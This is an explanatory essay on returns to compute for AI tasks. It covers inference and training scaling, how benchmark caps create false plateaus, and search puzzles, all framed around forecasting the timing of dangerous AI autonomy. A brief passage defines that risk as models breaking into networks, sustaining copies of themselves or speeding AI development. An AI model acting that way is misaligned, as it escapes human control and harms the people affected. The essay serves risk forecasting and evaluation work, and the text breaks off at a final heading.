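# Which tasks show poor returns to compute, and what that implies for the timing of AI risk

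## What returns to compute are

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system. Returns to compute are how much performance on a task improves when developers use more of it, usually stated per tenfold increase. Most leading systems today are large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers that learn to predict text and now also write software, prove theorems and operate computers. Much of their progress since 2020 has come from developers using more compute.

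Returns to compute vary greatly between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more inference compute than published tests normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, ten times the usual amount raised the average score by about 12 percentage points, though the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, more than 600 times the usual amount added 0.3 points. Anyone who forecasts an AI capability from growth in compute is assuming, often without saying so, that its returns will be closer to those on FrontierMath than to those on HealthBench.

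### Training and inference

Training compute is the computing power used to build a model. It covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference compute is the computing power a finished model uses while it works on a task. Researchers often count it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one task.

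A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use, whereas inference costs money each time. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, notes that this limits how far inference spending can rise before a model is too expensive to be useful. He also warns that inference spending can rise for different reasons. Returns to compute concern the same task at different budgets, but models use more tokens partly because people now give them larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in cybersecurity and software the compute an agent needs grows with the time a skilled human needs.

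Inference compute can partly substitute for training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger model's score by using 1.6 million tokens, while the larger one used about 111,000. Beyond some budget, though, a given model gains nothing from more tokens. Returns to reinforcement-learning compute look worse than returns to inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

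*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that a lab can also run a model at length as part of training, which blurs the line between training and inference compute. That spending belongs with training compute, since the lab pays for it once and the benefit stays in the model.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of about 4 a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Together these make effective compute grow by a factor of about 12 a year, so a task with weak returns to compute can still improve at a decent pace.

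A model can use inference compute serially, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on many separate attempts. A longer attempt gives the model more room to notice and fix mistakes. Separate attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has an independent 5% chance, 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Picking out a successful attempt requires a verifier, meaning anything that shows whether an answer is right, such as a unit test (a small program that checks another program), a proof checker or a working exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found parallel attempts most effective on self-contained questions and least effective where a model works step by step in an environment that its own actions change.

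### Four shapes of curve

A graph of score against compute can take four basic shapes, and a single curve may pass through several of them.

Under a **power law**, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The formula is y = kCᵃ, where y is the score and C is compute, and the curve is straight when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known power laws describe test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Loss falls as compute rises, usually towards a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard form as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor and α sets how quickly the loss above it shrinks.

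A **straight line on a log scale** means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so equal gains require exponentially more compute. AISI found roughly this pattern in its cybersecurity tests, where every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by the same number of points. No percentage can follow such a line past 100%, and a projection for AI-written computer programs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, flattens well before then. The projected pass rate is about 65% for a $10 million computing budget, 75% for $100 million, 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The first tenfold increase therefore adds 10 points, the second adds 5, and the next three add an average of a little over 3 each. Users had already beaten those rates by finding better ways to apply existing models, and curves of this kind don't include such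 improvements.

A **plateau** is a range of compute over which adding more brings almost no improvement. McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold at 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points for the last doubling before the budget runs out. Reinforcement learning tends to reach a plateau along an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of curve to pass rates and could predict the later part of a long run from its earlier part. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the ceiling did not depend on the problems alone.

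**Decline**, or inverse scaling, is performance that falls as model size, training compute or reasoning length rises. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a correct answer and then move away from it as they kept revising. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) leaves decline out of its mathematics because a developer can always discard a worse model and keep the older one. That is reasonable when someone can tell which model is worse, but without a verifier the extra compute can do real harm.

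Elasticity lets us compare the four shapes. It is the proportional change in score divided by the proportional change in compute. For large changes, it is calculated as log(y₂/y₁) / log(C₂/C₁), where y is the score and C is compute. Doubling compute doubles the score if the elasticity is 1, while 1% more compute raises the score by only 0.05% if the elasticity is 0.05. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes that a power law is a convenient summary of returns because its elasticity is the same at every level of compute.

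| Shape | Effect of ten times the compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, y = kCᵃ | Multiplies the score by 10ᵃ | Constant, equal to a |
| Straight line on a log scale | Adds b points | b / (2.3 × score), so it shrinks as the score rises |
| Plateau | Adds almost nothing | Close to zero |
| Decline | Lowers the score | Negative |

The shape of the returns curve also depends on the measure. A model that goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% reliability seems to be flattening out on a percentage scale, but it improves steadily if we count the nines. Fogelson and colleagues show that many familiar measures come in such pairs, one with a ceiling and one without, and that neither is correct in general. The percentage matters to a coder who checks every short piece of work, while a coder who wants to let the model work unsupervised for a week cares about the number of nines.

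Knowing which tasks show weak returns to compute would be of limited use if the answer differed for every model. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on twelve algorithmic puzzles, with token budgets from 1,000 to 16,000. They scored each puzzle by the area above its curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the budget, so a puzzle that models solve only with large budgets counts as complex. The order of the puzzles was largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That order had little to do with the puzzles' difficulty in classical computer science. Short puzzles done without tools are very different from a week of hacking, but the result supports treating weak returns as partly a property of the task.

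### A worked example: doubling accuracy

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established the early scaling laws at OpenAI. It found that test loss falls as compute grows, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord asks what the line means in ordinary terms. He defines accuracy, a, as the reciprocal of test loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 1/20th power of compute:

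a ∝ C^(1/20), and therefore C ∝ a²⁰.

Doubling a multiplies the compute by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The original graph shows the same relationship, with loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises about a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second). Ord argues that in most fields, people would take resource needs that grow as the 20th power of quality as proof that the method does not scale.

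Ord's figure of a million assumes that all of the loss can be removed. Some of what people write is unpredictable to any reader, so loss has a floor, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without one can understate the exponent more than twofold. Small differences in the exponent greatly change the compute required. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. Using the later Chinchilla scaling laws, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the removable part of the loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. Other evidence suggests worse returns. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that a single exponent describes the data poorly, with a value near 0.115 at small scale and only 0.032 at large scale. Ord's figure probably overstates the compute needed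 to approach the floor, but loss responds weakly to compute in all of these fits.

### Why a small gain in loss can be a large gain in use

Loss measures a model's average performance over all tokens, which few people care about in itself. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, that loss has a floor near 1.7 units per token. If a better model brings loss from 2.0 down to 1.9, the total falls by 5%, but the part above the floor falls by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. This can matter a lot for a task that requires 20 correct tokens in a row. If each token is independent, a simplification that Fogelson and colleagues also use, the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−LT), where L is the loss above the floor and T is the number of tokens. That chance rises about sevenfold, from 0.25% to 1.8%. Real tokens are not independent, so the size of the jump is only illustrative.

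*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss dropped below a particular threshold. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), lower pre-training loss strongly predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning.

Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than technical measures do, but they can also scale worse. Chess programs may keep getting stronger with more compute, but the extra strength doesn't help with beating the world champion, because a program on a cheap phone can already do that.

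### Time horizon

Loss and benchmark percentages are poor measures of how big a task a model can handle. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from seconds to many hours. The geometric mean of the successful attempts gives each task its human time, t. Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Finally the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shape running from 1 down to 0 as tasks get longer:

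p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so a model with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

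According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

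The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. There are also few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

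### Dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is the ability of an AI system to pursue a harmful course over many steps without human help, for example by breaking into networks, sustaining copies of itself or speeding up AI development. A model that only answers a harmful question does not have this ability, because a person must still act on the answer. How much weak returns to compute delay this risk depends on whether the tasks on which more compute improves performance little are the same tasks that dangerous autonomy requires.

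## When a plateau belongs to the test and not the task

A flat curve shows only that extra compute did not raise the score on one test. Sometimes more compute no longer helps with the task. In other cases the test kept the model from using the compute, and a developer or an attacker could get more out of the same model by changing a few settings. Forecasters who mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the task will expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do.

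Readers often can't tell from published scores whether a plateau comes from the test or the task. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources reporting results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 gave no token budget.

### How a test flattens a curve

The simplest cause is too little time or too few tokens. *AutoDataBench* (2026) scores AI agents on how well they write tasks that could help train other models. Agents normally get 45 minutes, and their scores are low. With 180 minutes, Kimi K3 raised its score on the same 24 starting tasks from 0.184 to 0.541. An agent can only find out how hard a draft task is for another model by running that model on it, and 45 minutes left too little time to do this and adjust the draft to the right difficulty.

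Limits on turns and time have the same effect. Public rankings for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering problems, cap agents at 50 to 250 turns (a turn is one action and its result). The median time limit in TerminalBench, which covers work on a computer's command line, is 15 minutes. Once an agent hits such a limit, a larger token budget doesn't help. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once, is also limited. Among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, it was as small as 200,000 tokens. An agent with a window that size can spend 10 million tokens on one attempt only if the software around it summarises or discards earlier work, and a poor summary can lose what the agent had already worked out.

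Many tests also allow only one attempt at each question. When McFadyen and colleagues let models try again, the best result so far rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. They left out that exam's multiple-choice questions because a model could have tried each option in turn.

Even with the same number of tokens, the ceiling depends on how the model uses them. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard programming tasks with up to 20,000 tokens. Longer reasoning and picking the best of many separate answers both levelled off well below 100%, while loops in which the model revised its code in response to feedback reached about 98% or more. At 1,000 tokens, however, picking the best answer led with 80%, against 58% for a simple feedback loop, so a test that stopped there would have favoured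 the method with the lower ceiling.

Scoring errors can also cause a plateau. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model levels off at 95%. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR removed flawed tasks in its 2026 update. McFadyen and colleagues dropped three of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the automatic scorer did not work reliably on them. A test can also be too easy. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of cybersecurity tests because, without it, models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

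### Raising the limits

McFadyen and colleagues loosened several of these limits at once. Their main experiment tested three generations of Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit up to 999 answers. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced earlier work with a summary. Each model tried each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times with only a message that the answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if a separate model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

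The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the one tested, with the paper's error bars. Where usual budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the starting point. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, so that all five can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
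|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |

TerminalBench gained nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath. Its raw gain looks almost as small as HealthBench's because its budget rose by little more than a third. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Software engineering therefore seems to have good returns over much of the range, and evaluators were already using enough tokens to get most of them. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from 625 times the tokens. The error bars are wide throughout, and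 on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam they are nearly as large as the gains.

McFadyen and colleagues used a curve's slope over the last doubling of the budget to judge whether it was still rising, and counted growth under 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all six had reached a plateau on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models reached a plateau early, while newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models reached a plateau before the budget ran out when they got no feedback. When the models got feedback on the same questions, both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 improved up to the limit, so at least for Opus 4, the plateau came from the lack of feedback.

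Without feedback, 34.5% of attempts on TerminalBench ran out of tokens, so a larger budget might well have helped. No attempt on HealthBench ran out. Every one ended because the model kept repeating itself, before it had used the 10 million tokens available.

Splitting the token budget among ten separate attempts and keeping the best one raised the share of HealthBench conversations above a pass mark from 50% to 78%. The pass mark was the median score, which makes this a cruder measure than the one in the table. The same change raised Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. HealthBench's plateau therefore applies to a single long attempt, and ten short attempts can get past it if someone can recognise the best answer. The test had a grader with criteria written by doctors, which a patient at home would not have.

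McFadyen and colleagues do not determine why long attempts fail to help on HealthBench. Models may lack the medical knowledge, or the grader, a small older model (GPT-4o-mini), may no longer be able to distinguish good answers from better ones. Newer models scored barely higher than older ones, which fits both explanations. Extra tokens could also have done some harm that the curves don't show, because each attempt was scored on its best answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one.

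### Reach, reliability and efficiency

An average score can plateau for different reasons. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten tasks. If it always solves the same five, more attempts won't help. If it solves each of the ten half the time, a few more attempts and a verifier will bring its score close to 100%.

McFadyen and colleagues use three measures to separate such cases. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

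They compared model generations on the five benchmarks and on AISI's short hacking challenges. Newer models had greater reach on all six and better reliability on all but HealthBench. The newer models used fewer tokens on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The gains in reach and reliability were often largest on the hardest tasks, which tend to need the most tokens, so a small token budget hides much of the progress. Averages can also hide losses. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

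### Time horizons at different budgets

A time horizon depends on the token budget as well as the model. AISI found that the best models' 80% horizon in cybersecurity rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, an elasticity of about 0.65. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range.

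This is partly because longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off before it affects short ones. A model that fails a ten-hour task under a tight cap might have solved it with more tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap hides more of their ability. An evaluator who kept the same cap for years could report a slowdown caused entirely by the cap.

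Few serious attackers would accept a limit of 2.5 million tokens to save money. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

Other time horizons may respond less to inference compute. Fogelson and colleagues, citing Ord, describe sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, which relies mostly on software tasks. AISI's sevenfold increase is good evidence about recent models in cybersecurity but weaker evidence about anything else.

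### Accuracy and error rates

The choice of scale can make steady improvement look like a plateau. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it cuts errors from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If that gain took ten times the tokens, it would count as weak growth under McFadyen and colleagues' rule.

Fogelson and colleagues avoid this by counting the nines. The number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. When errors are rare, ε is roughly the loss above its floor times the number of tokens in the answer. Since this excess loss is a power law in training compute, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining errors.

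That fraction is small. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, the same as halving the removable loss. So ten times the compute removes about 30% of errors, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 3 million times the compute. A tenfold increase would add 3 points for a model at 90% and 0.3 for a model at 99%. If a plateau is defined as a gain of less than 1 point, the model at 99% has plateaued and the model at 90% has not, although compute removes the same proportion of errors in both cases. The logarithmic scale shows that returns continue, but they still take a lot of compute. They can be worth it where mistakes do serious damage. METR (2026) notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

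Time horizons are also distorted, because difficulty hardly changes as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes in the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. A model that improves at a constant rate would move quickly through that range and then seem to slow down, even though its returns to compute had not changed.

### A plateau that looks real

No change of scale helps with questions that models keep getting wrong. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, looked for such questions in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 26 open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in the part that handles language. The questions came from four benchmarks of detailed images, which the researchers resized to between 224 and 4,096 pixels along the longer edge. Compute could therefore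 rise through a larger model or through more tokens describing the image. They fitted the share of wrong answers, L, with

L = e∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·R^(−β),

where N is the size of the language part and R is the number of image tokens. The floor, e∞, is the error that would remain if both grew without limit.

A floor in average accuracy can hide differences between questions, so Zhao and colleagues also followed single questions. They call the record of one question across all the sizes in one model series a trajectory. Of 19,890 trajectories, about 20% had accuracy above 90%, and 31% had accuracy below 20%, which they call ceiling-bound. In a subset with enough data to compare levels of compute, 5,392 trajectories were ceiling-bound, and 85.3% of these stayed below 20% accuracy in the quarter of settings with the most compute.

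This figure is partly circular because the researchers selected the trajectories for low average accuracy, and that average includes the settings with the most compute. In a stronger check, they used half of the settings to identify ceiling-bound trajectories and the other half to measure them. Accuracy on the second half was still only 7% to 9%. Each doubling of compute added 0.1 to 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 to 4.6 points for questions of medium difficulty. About 18% of the questions were ceiling-bound in all five model series, so the limit doesn't seem to come from one model design.

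Under a stricter definition, Zhao and colleagues also required that the model's probability for the correct answer stay low and nearly constant as compute rose. Between 8% and 10% of all trajectories in the subset met this definition, which is a safer estimate of how many really plateau than the third that were ceiling-bound. The type of skill explained 37% of the variation in fitted error floors, and the type of scene only 8%. Most floors for reading text were close to zero, but the estimated floor for reasoning about aerial and satellite images was 78%.

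Some of these questions may be faulty. At the highest compute, ceiling-bound trajectories had a mean accuracy of 8.6%, below the 25% that guessing would achieve with four options. Models favored wrong options, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

The test also left almost no room for reasoning, since models had to reply with a single letter and could write at most 48 tokens. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that even a cap of 300 tokens generally lowers scores. But tokens beyond 300 brought no improvement or made answers worse on RealWorldQA, and often on HallusionBench, which are both sets of questions about images. Longer reasoning would probably improve results on some of the ceiling-bound questions but not others. There is good evidence that scores plateau with larger models and sharper images, up to the sizes tested, but much weaker evidence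 that they plateau with more inference compute.

### A procedure for telling them apart

An evaluator who finds a flat curve can work through the following checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Look at how the failed attempts ended. If many ran out of tokens, turns or time, treat the score as a lower bound.

2. Read a sample of the failures. Check the answer key and have a person or a stronger model regrade some of the answers.

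3. Plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale beside the accuracy, and separate reach from reliability. A model that sometimes solves the remaining tasks is not stuck on them.

4. Keep the total budget the same and spend it differently, on separate attempts, on tools, or on revision with feedback from a verifier. Use only feedback that the model would have in real use. If the score rises, the plateau belonged to the method.

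5. Raise the budget tenfold or more, remove the turn limit, and let the model summarise earlier work. METR advises telling an agent its budget, because a sensible plan for a day's work differs from one for a week's. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a model's reach has stopped rising.

6. Repeat the test with newer models and with models from other developers. Choose the stubborn questions from one half of the results and measure them on the other half. If the same questions still defeat every model, the limit probably lies in the task, at least over the range of compute tested.

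## Combinatorial search

Some tasks have weak returns to compute even by generous measures, and exhaustive search is the clearest case. A combinatorial search looks for a good sequence or combination among many possible ones, such as a line of play in chess, a set of values that satisfies a formula, or a secret key. Checking one candidate usually takes little compute, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

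### The cost of looking ahead

Suppose a program has b choices at every step and examines every sequence of d steps. The number of sequences is b^d. If the program can afford to examine C of them, it can look

d = log C / log b

steps ahead. Ten times the compute therefore adds 1/log₁₀(b) steps, however far ahead the program could already look. This is a straight line on a log scale. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with 10 possible moves per turn. Looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

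A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. The base-10 logarithm of 35 is 1.54, so ten times the compute extends an exhaustive search by about 0.65 of a move, counting each player's turn as one move. Looking two moves further takes 1,225 times the compute.

Chess programs do better than this by pruning. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always examined the best moves first, it would need to look at only about b^(d/2) positions. That number still grows exponentially with depth, but each tenfold increase in compute would let the program search 1.3 moves deeper instead of 0.65. Real programs fall between the two figures because they don't know the best move in advance.

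| Choices per step | Extra steps from ten times the compute | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 35 (chess) | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 250 (roughly, Go) | 0.42 | 0.83 |

### Board games

Looking further ahead is useful only if it helps a player win games. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A lead of 242 points gives an expected score of about 80%, counting a draw as half a win.

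Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. Ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go.

Programmers also found better algorithms over those decades, so a comparison of this kind attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that ran a modern chess algorithm on a 1994 personal computer. It reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in the 1990s. The comparison may overstate the effect of compute only modestly, though, since Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

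*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) avoided this problem by using one algorithm throughout. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search and learns by playing itself, on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, but once a model played perfectly, more compute could not improve it. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

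Whether these returns are weak depends on the measure, as with error rates. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so equal gains in Elo multiply the odds by the same factor. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 4 in chess and about 18 in Hex, which corresponds to power laws in compute with exponents of about 0.6 and 1.25. The exponent varies with the game and the set-up. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar exponents for Connect Four and Pentago, but a different one when it applied the same formula to Jones's Hex data.

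Jones also measured how training and inference compute trade off. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the model needed to examine only a single position. Jones had thought of inference compute as much cheaper than training compute, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His later explanation was that inference has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. For language models, Ord's estimate implies that ten times the reinforcement-learning compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of only about three.

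### Puzzles for language models

A language model can also search in text, by writing down a possibility, checking it and going back if it fails. Reasoning models are trained to do this at length before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how well this works on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

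On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models pulled ahead at medium sizes. Beyond some size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although most were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that inference compute can improve reasoning only up to a point.

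Most of the argument that followed was about two of the puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

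*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objects that Tower of Hanoi solutions are long but require very little search, because a simple rule gives every move. The 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, five times what the models could write. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

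Length can't be the whole explanation, because models began to fail at about 8 disks, where the solution takes only 255 moves. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short before they have to. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that giving models the algorithm didn't help. So the models had difficulty carrying out a known procedure, which *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes to small random errors that accumulate.

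River Crossing does require search, but the original test was flawed. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people in all the larger puzzles, and Lawsen pointed out that such a boat cannot take six or more pairs across. The models had therefore scored zero on puzzles with no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, where a simple routine works for any number of pairs. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences lead to a solution and the model has to search.

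Fixing the test does not remove every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of the puzzle. If so, the failure is partly due to a lack of training data.

Logic grid puzzles give a cleaner measure of search. The solver must work out who lives in each house and what they like from clues such as "the person who drinks milk lives next to the cook". Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles for *ZebraLogic*. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, which is more than 10¹⁷ for the largest puzzles. Most models struggled when there were more than about 10⁷ possible grids.

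More parameters helped little. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model tested, solved 22.5% of medium puzzles, 1.5% of large ones and none of the very largest. Accuracy still fell as puzzles grew even when a puzzle counted as solved if any of 128 separate attempts was right. Longer reasoning helped much more. OpenAI's o1 used nearly ten times as many reasoning tokens as other models and solved 81% of all the puzzles, compared with 32.6% for Llama. In a long attempt, a model can use each contradiction to rule out many grids at once, while separate attempts repeat the same mistakes.

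The same pattern appears in 3-SAT, a standard problem in the theory of computation. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause gives a value for each of three true-or-false variables, and is satisfied if at least one variable has the value given. The task is to satisfy every clause or report that this is impossible. Random formulas with few clauses per variable are easy because many answers work, and those with many are easy because contradictions appear quickly. The hard ones lie near 4.267 clauses per variable, where about half of all random formulas have a solution.

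Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found that the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models fell to about 10% in this hard region. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was more accurate there than the other models were on easy formulas, and in its written reasoning it tried values and backtracked.

However, these formulas had at most 10 variables and so at most 1,024 combinations of values, which a simple program could check almost instantly. On the logic grids, models began to struggle when a conventional solver had to backtrack more than about 20 times, which is also very little work for a computer. At these sizes, the models failed because they lacked a reliable way to keep track of a search in text, not because the number of candidates grows exponentially.

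### Results from 2026

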